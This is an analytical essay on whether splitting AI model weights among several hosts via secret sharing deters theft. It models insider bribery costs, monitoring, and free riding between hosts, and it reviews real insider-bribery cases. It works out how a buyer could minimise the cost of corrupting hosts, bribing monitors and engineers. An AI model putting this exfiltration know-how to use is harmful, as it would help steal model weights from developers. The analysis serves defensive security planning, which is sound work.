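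The advantage of splitting looks bigger in terms of probability. Nevo doubts that the head of any AI lab has 50 employees they are 98% confident won't steal the weights. Even with 50 such employees, giving them all full access would leave about a 64% chance that at least one leaks the weights. Suppose two hosts each have 50 such employees and a thief needs someone at both. If the leaks are independent, the chance falls to about 40%. If only five people at each host have access, splitting reduces the chance from about 10% to about 1%, so it cuts the risk by a much larger proportion when few people can reach each share.

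The assumption that leaks at the two firms are independent is questionable. Two unconnected leakers would probably not give their shares to the same person, so the true chance of someone obtaining both is lower, though a determined buyer who approaches staff at both firms raises it.

Spreading control among more people doesn't always make corruption more expensive. *DAO Decentralization* (2023) studies organisations whose members vote with digital tokens. An outsider who wants a fixed number of tokens pays less to bribe many small holders than a few large ones, because large holders have more influence over the result and charge more. The outsider needs the same number of votes however many people hold them, whereas under secret sharing the buyer has to pay for each additional share the scheme requires.

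Splitting the weights can make them more expensive to steal from the hosts, but a buyer could instead look for one insider at the developer, which trained the weights and normally keeps a complete copy. If that person would accept 8 million dollars, the weights cost at most 8 million, however many hosts hold shares. Adding hosts also doesn't protect against an outside supplier of Beaver triples, who can recover the weights with the help of a single host.

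### Are the firms' incentives irrelevant or just not sufficient?

The firms' incentives still matter when employees decide. If the firms had nothing to lose, a buyer wouldn't need to bribe anyone in secret, because management could sell the share as an ordinary business deal and order the staff to hand it over. In the running example, the firms' exposure makes this route cost 20 billion dollars.

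The firm's potential loss also gives it a reason to watch its employees, which raises q. Becker's calculation treats the chance of detection as fixed, but Spengler describes an objection by the political scientist George Tsebelis, who showed that the results can change when an inspector decides how hard to look. The firm's losses can therefore affect what an attacker would have to pay an insider, though how much the firm would spend on watching its staff is a separate question.

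The weak version, that the firms' incentives are not sufficient, follows from the definition of corruption cost. Management is one of the groups that can release a share, so corrupting the cheapest group at a firm never costs more than the firm exposure. The corruption cost of a scheme therefore can't exceed the sum of the t smallest firm exposures, but it can be much lower. In the running example, the firms' joint exposure is four times the value of the weights, but the engineers' combined price is only 1/500 to 1/250 of that value.

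Even under the weak version, a split scheme can be hard to corrupt. In a 2-of-2 scheme, the buyer needs both shares, so one host whose staff nobody could bribe for less than 5 billion dollars would be enough to protect the weights on the hosts' side. A t-of-n scheme needs n − t + 1 such hosts, or three in a 3-of-5 scheme, because the buyer can then get at most t − 1 shares elsewhere. For a given number of hosts, a higher threshold reduces how many have to be this hard to corrupt. A developer who wanted to rely on such hosts would have to know who at those firms can copy a share.

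## What do models with firms as players leave out?

An engineer who secretly sells a share of the weights bypasses management, but whether a bribe works depends largely on decisions management made, often years earlier, about whom to hire, who gets access and how closely to watch the staff. Models with firms as players leave these decisions out.

Economists call the underlying difficulty the principal-agent problem. A principal, here the host firm, wants an agent, here the engineer, to act in its interest but can't fully observe what the agent does. Firms often respond by paying for results, such as with sales commissions. That doesn't help much with a share of model weights, because the result, whether anyone has copied the share, is as hard to observe as the engineer's behaviour. The firm has to rely on signs such as access logs, which are ambiguous because an engineer may open the file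 to repair a server or to steal the share.

The same problem arises at several levels. The developer relies on the host firm, the firm's management relies on a security team, and the security team relies on engineers it can't watch all the time. Firm-level models cover only the developer's relationship with the firm.

### Collusion inside a firm

*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole 1985; journal version 1986) studies what happens when an owner hires a supervisor who makes a private deal with the worker. The worker knows something the owner doesn't, such as whether a job is easy or hard. The supervisor sometimes finds proof of it, which she can hide but can't forge.

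In a simplified version with invented numbers, the owner pays 100 dollars an hour, and a hard job takes 100 hours while an easy one takes 60. Without proof that a job is easy, the owner has to pay for 100 hours, or the hard jobs wouldn't get done. A worker with an easy job therefore earns an extra 4,000 dollars if the supervisor hides her proof, and would pay the supervisor up to that much to hide it.

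Tirole's solution is a contract that makes such a deal unprofitable. If the owner pays the supervisor 4,000 dollars whenever she proves that a job is easy, the worker can't outbid the owner. The owner can recover some of this by lowering the supervisor's ordinary salary, since she can expect to earn the reward sometimes, but a supervisor who dislikes an uncertain income will want something extra. The owner can also pay for only 80 hours when there is no proof. Some hard jobs then remain unfinished, but the worker gains only 2,000 dollars from the supervisor's silence, so a reward of 2,000 is enough. Either way, the owner is worse off even if no collusion takes place. Tirole concludes that the possibility of collusion can considerably reduce both supervisory effort and communication within an organisation.

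The contract works because the owner controls the size of the gain that the worker uses to pay the bribe. A host firm can't control the gain that funds a bribe from outside. In the running example, the weights are worth 5 billion dollars to a buyer, and the firm's employment contracts don't change that. To outbid the buyer, the firm would have to offer its staff more for reporting the theft than the buyer offers for silence, without knowing the buyer's offer.

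The buyer can also bribe the people who monitor employees. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, extended Tirole's model to include a supervisor who takes money in advance to stop monitoring. They found that the owner can ignore such deals if monitoring is likely to produce information at a low cost. But in their model the money still comes from the worker, so the finding may not carry over to a buyer with billions to spend.

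Suppose a guard at firm A reviews the access logs. If the guard does this work, the engineer has a 50% chance of getting caught and an acceptance price of 5 million dollars. If the guard looks away, the chance falls to 15% and the price to 1.5 million. A buyer who can bribe the guard for 1 million dollars therefore pays 2.5 million in total instead of 5 million, so the guard's work raises the cost of firm A's share by 1 million instead of 3.5 million. Monitoring by people can't add more to the buyer's cost than the price of corrupting those people.

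### Won't a firm with billions at stake watch its staff?

The best defense of these models is that a firm with 20 billion dollars to lose will spend whatever it takes to keep its staff honest. Its incentives would then affect the engineer too, through cameras, audits and background checks. Whether they do depends on how well these measures work.

Let m be the number of units of monitoring that a host firm buys, at a cost c of 10 million dollars each. Let x(m) be the chance that an insider gives up the firm's share while the model is in service, and let L be the firm's loss if that happens, 20 billion dollars. The firm chooses m to minimise

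c·m + x(m)·L

Without monitoring, x is 10% and the expected loss is $2 billion. The firm keeps buying monitoring until the next unit costs as much as it saves.

Suppose monitoring reduces risk quickly, with x = 0.1·e^(−m), so that each unit removes 63% of the remaining risk. The marginal saving per unit is then x·L, and the firm stops when this equals c, which leaves a risk of c/L, or 0.05%. If risk falls more slowly, with x = 0.1/(1 + m), the first unit halves it, but cutting it to a tenth of its starting level takes nine units. The firm then stops when (1 + m)² is 200, which leaves a risk of about 0.7%.

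| | Fast curve | Slow curve |
|---|---|---|
| Units of monitoring | 5.3 | 13.1 |
| Spending on monitoring | 53 million | 131 million |
| Remaining risk | 0.05% | 0.7% |
| Remaining expected loss | 10 million | 141 million |
| Remaining risk if L were only 1 billion | 1% | 3.2% |

So the reply is partly right. On either curve, a firm with a lot to lose cuts the risk to a small fraction of what it was. But the firm on the slow curve spends two and a half times as much and is still 14 times as likely to lose its share. Doubling the potential loss L halves the remaining risk on the fast curve but reduces it by only 29% on the slow one. A firm-level model includes L but not x(m), so in that model the two firms are equally safe.

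If monitoring can't stop the people responsible for 2 percentage points of the original 10% risk, the firm in the fast case ends up at 2.05%, and no potential loss, however large, would bring the risk below 2%. This is a realistic worry because even leading AI developers acknowledge that they can't yet defend against the most sophisticated insiders.

Monitoring can also backfire. Joshi, Rios and Rios (2019), in *Insider threat modeling*, warn that it can make employees feel distrusted or intruded upon. They may then ignore security procedures or work around them, which makes an insider attack more likely to succeed. If each unit on the fast curve also adds 0.1 percentage points of risk in this way, the firm stops after 4.2 units, with a risk of 0.57%. Even a firm with unlimited losses at stake couldn't get its risk below 0.56%.

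A firm would find it hard to learn which curve it is on, because it can't tell from its own experience whether its chance of losing a share is 0.05% or 0.7% per model. On the slow curve, a host that served a hundred models in turn would have about an even chance of never losing a share, and it might not notice a loss if one occurred.

There is some reason to worry that risk falls only slowly as monitoring increases. Monitoring can deter insiders by raising their chance of getting caught, or it can stop a copy of the weights from leaving the building. Deterrence has a limited effect, because a buyer who would pay billions can easily cover an insider's personal loss. Against such a buyer, the remaining risk depends mostly on whether the firm can physically stop a copy from leaving.

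The calculation also understates the remaining risk by assuming that the firm loses 20 billion dollars whenever its share leaks. If only half of all leaks came to light, the expected loss from a leak would be 10 billion dollars, and the remaining risk would rise to 0.1% on the fast curve and 1% on the slow one. A firm might even prefer not to know about a leak, because an audit that finds one months later can't bring the share back, but the firm might have to report what it found.

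### When two hosts rely on each other

In a 2-of-2 scheme, one leaked share without the other means no stolen model and probably no scandal. Firm 1 therefore loses 20 billion dollars only if both shares leak, and the quantity it minimises becomes

c·m₁ + x₁(m₁)·x₂·L

where x₁ and x₂ are the two firms' risks. The safer firm 2 is, the less firm 1 gains by being careful. If firm 2 has cut its risk to 0.05%, firm 1 could save at most 10% of 0.05% of 20 billion dollars, which is 1 million, even by removing its own risk altogether. One unit of monitoring costs 10 million, so firm 1 buys none.

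This is a free-rider problem, in which people contribute too little to something that protects everyone. *System Reliability and Free Riding* (Varian) analyses it for systems whose reliability depends on the sum of everyone's efforts, on the smallest effort or on the largest. Two hosts on the fast curve are an example of the first case, because their joint risk is 0.01·e^(−(m₁ + m₂)). The risk depends on the smallest effort if every host has a complete copy of the weights, since a thief can go to the least careful one. It depends on the largest if a thief needs every share and can get past any defence except the best.

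On the fast curve, each firm that monitors at all stops adding monitoring when x₁·x₂·L equals c. The joint risk is therefore 0.05%, the same as if one firm hosted the whole model. In one possible outcome, firm 1 does no monitoring and its risk stays at 10%, while firm 2 lowers its risk to 0.5%. Together they spend about 30 million dollars on monitoring, compared with 53 million for a single host, but the weights are no safer.

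If the firms have different amounts to lose, the one with more to lose buys the monitoring. In this example, a small host that would lose 1 billion dollars wouldn't buy any, even if the other host bought none.

Adding hosts can even raise the risk. *Redundancy and Reliability* (Cheng, 2005) shows that a system with more redundancy can be less reliable because of free riding. Suppose that a host can't buy monitoring by the unit and has to choose between no controls, with a 10% risk, and a complete set for 250 million dollars, with a 0.1% risk. A single host would cut its expected losses by almost 2 billion dollars, so it buys the controls. If there are two hosts and neither has controls, the first to buy them would cut its own expected losses by only 198 million dollars, so neither does, even though the purchase would save the two firms 396 million dollars together. The joint risk is then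 1%, ten times as high as with one host.

The developer can repair this by charging each host for losing its own share, whether or not the other share leaks. The benefit of care then no longer shrinks as the other host becomes safer. The table shows the chance that both shares leak, or for a single host the chance that the whole model does:

| Arrangement | Fast curve | Slow curve |
|---|---|---|
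| One host with the whole model | 0.05% | 0.7% |
| Two hosts, each losing 20 billion only if both shares leak | 0.05% | 0.14% |
| The same, plus a 2 billion penalty for losing one's own share | 0.002% | 0.04% |
| Two hosts, each losing 20 billion if its own share leaks | 0.000025% | 0.005% |

A penalty a tenth the size of the firm's other losses cuts the joint risk by a factor of about 20 on the fast curve and about three on the slow one. But the penalty can only be applied if someone finds out that a share has leaked. A single stolen share will never turn up as a suspicious rival product, as a whole stolen model might. The evidence is mostly in the host's own logs, and the penalty gives the host a reason not to report what it finds there. The developer would need its own way to detect leaks, as well as a contract that makes the host pay.

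### One buyer at every host

The figures for two hosts also multiply the firms' risks, which is right for accidental leaks but not when one buyer approaches both firms.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a serious buyer goes after a model split between two hosts, and that such a buyer has a 50% chance of succeeding at each host, independently of the other. Each firm then has a 10% chance of losing its share. The chance that both lose their shares is 20% times 50% times 50%, or 5%, not the 1% that comes from multiplying the two firms' risks.

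In general, if a buyer turns up with probability p and succeeds at each of two hosts with probability s, both shares leak with probability p·s². Multiplying the firms' risks gives p²·s², which is too low by a factor of 1/p. If a thief needs three shares, the factor is 1/p², or 25 when p is 20%. The error is largest when serious buyers are rare. The two careful hosts in the table each have a risk of 0.05%. If that comes from a 1% chance of a buyer who succeeds 5% of the time at each host, the joint risk is 0.0025%, or one in 40,000. That is a hundred times the table's figure of one in four million.

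Firms that wrongly assume leaks are independent will also monitor too little. On the fast curve, two hosts that make this assumption aim for a joint risk of 0.05%. If there is a 20% chance of a common buyer, the actual joint risk is 0.25%.

Even the 5% may be too low, because success at one host can make success at the other more likely. Once the buyer has bought firm A's share, firm B's share alone is worth the full 5 billion dollars, so the buyer can raise the offer or try a second employee. The hosts may also use the same security software or contractors, so a method that works at one may work at the other.

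A single buyer is easier to stop in one respect, because if an engineer at firm A reports being approached, firm B could be on its guard the same day. But if the hosts don't know about each other, only the developer can pass on the warning.

### Games with a defender, an attacker and an insider

Some cybersecurity researchers do treat insiders as players with their own interests. They mostly study advanced persistent threats, in which a well-funded attacker tries to stay inside an organisation's systems for a long time. The players are a defender, an outside attacker and an insider who may help the attacker.

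In Chen, Chen and Hong (2022), in *Defense for Advanced Persistent Threat with Inadvertent or Malicious Insider Threats*, the attacker gradually takes over an organisation's resources while the defender wins them back. A malicious insider can sell the attacker information about the defences. The insider's payoff includes the sale price and a cost for the risk of getting caught. It turns out that the insider sells either everything or nothing. If f is the fraction of resources that the defender holds in the long run and r is a number for how heavily the risk weighs on the insider, the insider sells everything when

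f² − r > 1/2

If r is zero, the insider sells once the defender holds more than 71% of the resources. The threshold rises to 84% if r is 0.2, and the insider never sells if r is 0.5 or more. A stronger defence against the outside attacker makes the insider more willing to sell, because the price in this model rises with the amount that is still secure. The same could be true of model weights, since a buyer who can't break in from outside has more reason to pay someone inside.

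Chen and colleagues also compare malicious insiders with careless ones, who leak information unintentionally. They advise a more active defence against careless insiders, although malicious ones cost the organisation more. In their model, a formula sets the price of the information, so the attacker can't raise it to win over a reluctant insider, whereas a buyer of model weights would.

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Coincidence analysis of Stackelberg and Nash equilibria in three-player leader-follower security games*, compare two versions of a game between a defender, an insider and an attacker. In one, the defender moves first, the insider sees this and decides what to sell, and the attacker moves last. In the other, all three choose without seeing what the others do. They work out when the defender's best strategy is the same in both versions. When it is, a firm can choose a level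 of monitoring without knowing whether its staff will notice. Otherwise, a firm that relies on visible monitoring as a deterrent may have chosen the wrong level for staff who aren't paying attention.

*BG-FlipIn* (Jiao, Chen and Hong, 2025) models a defender who doesn't know what type of insider is present. It builds on FlipIt, a game in which two players secretly take control of a resource from each other and every move has a cost. The insider can be malicious (stealing for personal gain), careless, or corrupt (paid by the attacker). The defender knows only how likely each type is, which makes this a Bayesian game. In equilibrium, the defender gets a positive payoff only by moving more often than the attacker. For example, if a move costs the attacker five times as much as the defender, the defender's payoff is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8 without an insider and 0.5 with a corrupt insider who leaks 30%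 of the resource.

Jiao and colleagues tested their approach on three rented Amazon servers, with an insider whose type kept changing. Over 36 runs, a defender who planned for the mix of types had a total payoff of 8.7. A defender who guessed one type at a time had 5.3, and the guess was guaranteed to be right in only a quarter of the runs.

This game is weak on bribery because it assumes that the attacker's reward is always larger than the corrupt insider's cost, so the insider always takes it and leaks as much as possible. In the terms of the bribery calculation, the bribe always exceeds the acceptance price. Deterrence can't affect the insider in this game, but only because of this assumption. The insider's payoff doesn't include a chance of getting caught, which the defender could raise.

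Joshi and colleagues do take detection into account, in a game between an organisation and an insider. The organisation sets up its defences, the insider decides whether and how to attack, and the organisation responds. The response depends on whether the organisation has identified the culprit, because an insider who hasn't been identified can attack again. They don't assume that each side knows what the other wants, so the organisation puts probabilities on the insider's preferences and chooses its best action given those. That suits a host firm, which can't know what its engineers would accept, but the game doesn't include an outside buyer as a separate player.

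None of these games has more than one organisation to defend, so each describes a single host at best, and the free-rider problem can't arise there. Joshi and colleagues mention that earlier researchers merged all defenders into one player by assuming that they coordinate. That assumption may be fair for departments of the same company, but competing cloud providers don't coordinate their security.

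They also discuss insider attacks by several people, and suggest treating a team as one attacker and modelling independent attackers separately. Neither approach fits two engineers at different hosts who sell to the same buyer. The engineers have never met, so they aren't a team, but each theft is harmless without the other, so it makes no sense to model them separately.

FlipIt also doesn't fit stolen weights because its defender can always take the resource back, whereas a developer can't take back a copied file. The closest the developer can come is to issue new shares. A version of FlipIt for split weights would therefore need several defenders and a buyer who tries to collect t shares before the next issue, and the game would end if the buyer succeeded.

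## What have insiders been paid, and how often do they refuse?

The bribes in the calculations so far were hypothetical, but court records and company statements describe some real ones. In those cases, insiders took between a few hundred thousand dollars and perhaps $10 million, and the damage was about 8 to 200 times the total paid. It is much harder to estimate how often people refuse such offers, because refusals rarely become public.

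### Hacking tools sold to a Russian broker

Peter Williams was general manager of Trenchant, a part of the American defence contractor L3Harris that makes hacking software for the US government and selected allies. Over three years he copied eight components from the company's secure network and sold them to a Russian broker that resells such tools, including to the Russian government. He pleaded guilty in October 2025, and in February 2026 a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison.

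The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* puts the company's loss at $35 million. The federal prosecutor in Washington said Williams sold the components for up to $4 million in cryptocurrency. The court ordered him to forfeit $1.3 million, along with cryptocurrency, a house, watches and jewellery. The $1.3 million may be closer to what he received, since the department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty* describes the payment as a promise of millions.

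Williams and the broker signed written contracts that set a price for each sale and further payments for technical support. No court would have enforced the contracts, but the two sides kept trading. Distrust between buyer and seller, one of the obstacles to buying shares of model weights, evidently didn't stop them.

Williams's case also gives a rough idea of how small he thought the risk was. An insider who has to give up the bribe if caught, and who feels no guilt, gains from accepting when the chance of getting caught is below B/(B + D), where B is the bribe and D the personal loss. If Williams stood to lose 10 million dollars, like the engineers in the running example, accepting 4 million made sense only if he put his chance of getting caught below 29%, and accepting 1.3 million only if he put it below 12%. These estimates are crude, because he made several separate sales and may have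 had less to lose. The Justice Department's two announcements don't explain how investigators caught him, so it's hard to tell how badly he misjudged the risk.

### Bribes at an AT&T call centre

Muhammad Fahd paid staff at an AT&T call centre in Washington State to unlock phones that customers had bought at a subsidised price or in instalments. Once a phone was unlocked, its owner could leave AT&T's network and stop paying. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Fraudster Sentenced to Prison for Long Running Phone Unlocking Scheme* reports AT&T's count of 1,900,033 phones and a loss of $201.5 million.

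Fahd paid AT&T employees more than a million dollars in bribes, according to court documents cited in The Record's *Man who bribed AT&T employees to install malware on the company's network*. That is a little over 50 cents per phone, while AT&T lost about 106 dollars on each. One insider received 428,500 dollars over five years, according to the indictment described in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Leader of Conspiracy to Illegally Unlock Cell Phones for Profit Extradited* (2019).

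AT&T changed its unlocking system in 2013, which made the work harder for the bribed staff. Fahd then hired a software developer, and the insiders installed malware that let him unlock phones from Pakistan. AT&T dismissed some of the people involved, but others carried on. Prosecutors charged Fahd in 2017, five years after the scheme began. Three of the insiders had pleaded guilty by August 2019, and a judge sentenced Fahd to 12 years in 2021.

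The court orders are a rare measure of how much of a firm's loss falls on its employees. The judge ordered Fahd to repay 200.6 million dollars. Courts ordered the bribed employees together to repay the remaining 877,000 dollars or so, about 0.4% of AT&T's loss. That is far less than the quarter that each engineer in the running example would have to bear.

### A negotiator who worked for both sides

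Ransomware is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Victims often hire a specialist to negotiate with the attackers. Angelo Martino did this work at DigitalMint, an American company, while the ransomware gang BlackCat paid him for information about his clients, including their insurance limits.

Five of those clients paid a total of $75.3 million between April and September 2023, according to CyberScoop's *Former DigitalMint ransomware negotiator who duped clients sentenced to 70 months*. The largest payments were $26.8 million from a nonprofit and $25.7 million from a financial company. Martino received a portion of the ransoms, and authorities have seized about $10 million of his assets. He pleaded guilty in April 2026 and was sentenced to 70 months in prison that July.

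DigitalMint says that it ran background checks and knew nothing until the Justice Department contacted it in April 2025, a year and a half after the last of these ransoms. Court records show that Martino was already committing crimes when the company hired him in 2022, so the checks missed this. The company's clients bore most of the direct damage, much as a developer would if a host's engineer sold the host's share of the weights.

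Martino also attacked companies directly with two other security professionals: Kevin Martin, a colleague at DigitalMint, and Ryan Goldberg, who worked at a different firm. They extorted about 1.2 million dollars from one victim, kept 80% and split it three ways, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Americans Who Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Using ALPHV BlackCat Ransomware Sentenced*. That comes to about 320,000 dollars each. Martin and Goldberg received four years in prison. Nobody had to bribe them separately, which is a problem for any rule that relies on two colleagues to check each other.

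### Coinbase's support agents

Criminals bribed customer-service agents at Coinbase, the largest American cryptocurrency exchange, to copy customers' personal data, then demanded 20 million dollars to keep it private. Coinbase refused and disclosed the theft in May 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company expected to spend 180 to 400 million dollars on repairs and on reimbursing customers.

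Coinbase had some warning, having caught some agents "accessing data without business need" in earlier months, according to its regulatory filing quoted in Value the Markets' *Coinbase said cyber crooks stole customer information and demanded $20 million ransom*. In December 2025, its chief executive announced that Indian police had arrested a former agent, according to Bloomberg Law's *Coinbase Says Former Agent Arrested In India Over Exchange Hack* (2025).

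Coinbase estimated what the theft cost it but did not disclose the size of the bribes. Molly White, who writes a newsletter about the cryptocurrency industry, notes that the offshore agents reportedly earned less than 5,000 dollars a year. Even if ten agents had each received ten years' pay, the total would have been at most 500,000 dollars, or 0.1 to 0.3% of Coinbase's loss. The calculation that put the engineer's lost pay at 6 million dollars in the running example would put an agent's at 75,000 dollars.

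### An offer that a Tesla employee reported

In the summer of 2020 a Russian named Egor Kriuchkov offered an employee at Tesla's battery factory in Nevada money to install malware on the company's network. His group planned to copy data and threaten to publish it unless Tesla paid. The employee reported the offer to Tesla, which called the FBI, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Russian National Pleads Guilty to Conspiracy to Introduce Malware*.

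Fortune (2020) reported that agents then monitored the conversations, in which the group said it hoped to extort $4 million. The agents arrested Kriuchkov 19 days after he revealed the plan.

Prosecutors put Kriuchkov's offer at a million dollars in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Russian National Arrested for Conspiracy to Introduce Malware* (2020), but the judge put it at 500,000, according to SecurityWeek's *Russian to be Deported After Failed Tesla Ransomware Plot*. She sentenced him to 10 months, roughly the time he had already served, and ordered him to pay 14,825 dollars for the time Tesla spent investigating.

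Either amount would probably have been several years' pay for a factory employee. But Kriuchkov would have paid only after the malware was in place, so the employee would have had to trust him to pay. The employee may have refused partly for that reason, as well as out of conscience or fear of prison.

### How do the payments compare with the losses?

| Case | Payment to insiders (dollars) | Loss (dollars) | Payment as a share of loss |
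|---|---|---|---|
| Trenchant manager | 1.3 to 4 million | 35 million | 4 to 11% |
| AT&T call-centre staff | over 1 million | 201.5 million | about 0.5% |
| Ransom negotiator | about 10 million in seized assets | 75.3 million, paid by clients | about 13% |
| Coinbase support agents | no figure | 180 to 400 million | no figure |
| Tesla employee | 0.5 to 1 million, refused | 4 million, the planned ransom | 12.5 to 25% |

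The negotiator's ratio is the least certain, because seized assets can include money from other crimes and leave out money already spent.

These cases only put limits on an insider's acceptance price, the smallest bribe they would take. An accepted payment is an upper limit and a refused offer is a lower one. The AT&T employee who got 428,500 dollars might have settled for half of that. The Tesla employee's price was above 500,000 or a million dollars, and it may be that no amount would have been enough.

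The bribes were not proportional to the employers' losses. The ratios in the last column differ by a factor of more than 20, and AT&T's case has the smallest ratio despite having the largest loss among the cases with a known ratio. That fits a formula that leaves out the firm's loss, although so few cases from such different jobs can't prove much.

The gap may have more to do with what the sellers knew. Williams worked in the business of selling hacking tools and would have known roughly what a buyer would pay. Martino took a cut of each ransom. The call-centre workers sold a routine task that plenty of their colleagues could also do. An engineer at a host firm who understood what the weights were worth might also hold out for a cut instead of a price based on their own risk.

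That could make the weights far more expensive. If each of the two engineers in the running example received 13% of the 5 billion dollars, as Martino apparently did of the ransoms, they would get about 660 million each. The buyer would pay 1.3 billion instead of 10 to 20 million and still gain 3.7 billion. At 25% each, the highest figure in the Tesla plot, four insiders would take the full 5 billion, so a threshold of four or more would leave the buyer nothing. But a buyer has good reason to look for insiders who would accept less.

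The sentences in these cases, which ranged from 48 to 87 months, can also be used to check the running example's assumption that fines and prison equal a personal loss of 4 million dollars. If the whole 4 million stands for prison, each year is valued at about 550,000 dollars for an 87-month sentence and 1 million for a 48-month sentence. Some people would value their freedom more highly, but the assumption doesn't look absurdly low.

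The courts also took back what money they could find. Williams and Martino both lost houses, which suggests that an insider in the United States should expect to forfeit a bribe if caught. In the running example, the acceptance price of 10 million dollars for an insider who forfeits the bribe if caught is therefore more realistic than the 5 million for one who keeps it.

### Thefts from AI companies

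In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. *When Trusted Access Becomes A Threat* (McConnell, 2026) describes evidence that Ding moved more than 1,000 files to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and May 2023. The files covered the chips and supercomputers that Google uses to train and run large AI models. Google noticed unusual activity and reported it.

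Ding founded a company in China while still at Google, and no buyer bribed him the way Fahd bribed the AT&T staff. The U.S. Department of Justice accused him of working to enrich himself and two Chinese companies. McConnell compares him with Xiaorong You, a chemist who stole drink-can coating formulas worth about 120 million dollars. She also planned her own company in China, with substantial backing from the Chinese government. A stake in a business can be worth far more than a cash bribe, and the buyer doesn't need the money in advance. An engineer with access to one share of model weights would find it harder to do this alone, because one share is useless without the others.

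The second case is still before the courts, and the defendant has pleaded not guilty. On 30 September 2026, a team searching OpenAI's offices for surveillance equipment found a hidden recorder in a conference room. OpenAI traced it to an engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, and the FBI arrested him in October. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data, according to Khaleej Times' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting bug in office* (2026).

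Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings* (2026) reports that the indictment charges the former OpenAI engineer with intercepting conversations, not with espionage or stealing trade secrets. Prosecutors offered no motive at first. In November they said they had found hundreds of audio files on his computer, including dozens of recordings made at OpenAI in September, and that he had been in frequent contact with people affiliated with the Saudi government. The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026) also reports that he denied stealing secrets for Saudi Arabia and that his lawyer said he has no special or covert ties to its government.

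A Saudi royal had tried to recruit Alfozan for a new AI venture, according to a report in The Indian Express. If prosecutors could show that the recruitment attempt was connected to the recordings, the case would look more like a job offer than a bribe, but they haven't charged any such connection. In early December they asked the judge to return him to custody because of his ties to Saudi Arabia, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026). He was free on a million-dollar bond at the time, and his lawyer said he was complying with its terms, according to Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026).

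Neither case involves an alleged payment for model weights, but a government has paid an insider at a large technology company before. Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, gave Saudi Arabia private information about its critics in exchange for hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to a Wall Street Journal article in Mint. A US court found him guilty in 2022, and he received 42 months in prison. The information mattered because of what a government could do to those critics, so Twitter's financial loss would be a poor measure of what he sold.

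The same article reports that OpenAI has warned staff in training sessions that outsiders may offer them money, and that Anthropic and Google have given similar warnings.

### What criminals offer for access

Two security companies published studies in 2026 of the online markets where criminals look for insiders, and the prices are mostly low. TrendAI, part of Trend Micro, found offers of 1,000 to 7,000 dollars for restoring a banned social-media account, and one of 1,000 dollars a day for a FedEx employee who could enter tracking information. Access for sale ranged from a login to a government-linked platform, for a few hundred dollars, to administrator-level control of large companies' systems, according to ITPro's *'The easiest way into a company isn't always through a vulnerability anymore'* (2026).

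Even 1,000 dollars a day would come to 365,000 dollars a year, less than the engineer in the running example earns legally. These figures are also asking prices and advertised offers, and some of the advertisers may be cheating each other.

Intel 471, which monitors criminal forums, analysed 85 records. According to Help Net Security's *Criminal recruiters want people on your payroll*, transport companies appeared in 19 of them, technology companies in 17 and telecoms companies in 15. FedEx and UPS each appeared nine times. The article names no large cloud host, although some records concerned privileged access to companies' systems. According to the article, the sample doesn't measure how common insider threats are in each industry.

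The markets are therefore most informative about small tasks that thousands of people can perform. A buyer looking for a share of a leading AI model's weights would need one of a handful of specialists and probably wouldn't advertise, so Williams's sales are a better guide to such a deal than the price of a restored account.

TrendAI says that workers rarely join a company intending to betray it, and suggests that workplace culture, money problems and general dissatisfaction may change their minds later. In the bribery calculation, this means the moral cost of selling can fall while someone is in the job, so an engineer who would have refused any sum when hired might accept one five years later. Some people, like Martino, are dishonest from the start, though.

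### How often do people refuse?

The only refusal described in any detail here is the Tesla employee's, which became public because the employee reported the approach and the FBI made an arrest. Refusals that nobody reports leave no record. SecurityWeek mentions at least one other failed attempt by Kriuchkov's associates, at a company the court documents don't name.

Ransom negotiation suggests that many approaches to insiders may never become public. An executive at one negotiation firm told Lyngaas, in *The ‘groundbreaking’ case of the cyber experts who allegedly broke bad*, that ransomware gangs have long tried to build direct relationships with such firms. If so, many negotiators must have had a chance to do what Martino did, but very few have faced charges. Perhaps most of them refused. Some may also have accepted and got away with it, and a senior Justice Department official told Lyngaas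 that investigators had heard rumours of misconduct for years.

In a survey by Cifas, a British fraud-prevention organisation, one in eight people in Britain said that they had sold company logins or knew someone who had. Because that figure includes people who only know a seller, the share who have sold logins themselves could be much lower. If each respondent knew 50 people well enough to hear about such a sale, one seller in every 400 people would be enough to produce that result.

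It is almost impossible to work out a refusal rate from public cases, because some sales and refusals never come to light. Suppose the public record held four sales for every refusal. If half of all sales but only one refusal in a hundred became public, people would have accepted about 7% of offers. If only one sale in twenty became public, and still one refusal in a hundred, they would have accepted 44%.

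Security consultants also have to guess how many cases go undetected. Randy Watt, whose firm sells threat assessments, told the Wall Street Journal, "Catching one guy means there are half a dozen out there". Taken literally, this would mean that about one insider in seven (14%) gets caught, which is close to the 15% that Shamis and colleagues borrowed from research on cartels. Watt gave no data for his estimate.

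The cases that reach court probably aren't typical of successful sales either. Williams stole components over three years and sold them under several contracts, and Fahd's scheme ran for five years, which gave investigators many chances to notice. If each sale carried an independent 10% chance of exposure, someone who made eight sales would have a 57% chance of getting caught, while someone who sold a share of model weights once would have a 10% chance. Repeat sellers are therefore overrepresented in court cases, and an insider who judges by those cases may overestimate the danger of a single sale.

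For a buyer who approaches employees one at a time, the number who would report the offer matters more than the number who would refuse it. Suppose that 10% of the people with access would accept, 10% would report the offer, and 80% would refuse and keep quiet. The attempt ends at the first acceptance or report, and either is equally likely to come first, so the buyer has a 50% chance of success at one host. If the model is split between two hosts and a report at either one stops the buyer, the chance of getting both shares is 25%.

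Now suppose that 45% would report the offer and 45% would refuse but keep quiet. The share who accept is still 10%, but the buyer's chance of success drops to 18% at one host and about 3% at both. In this calculation, the Tesla employee's report would matter much more than the refusal alone.

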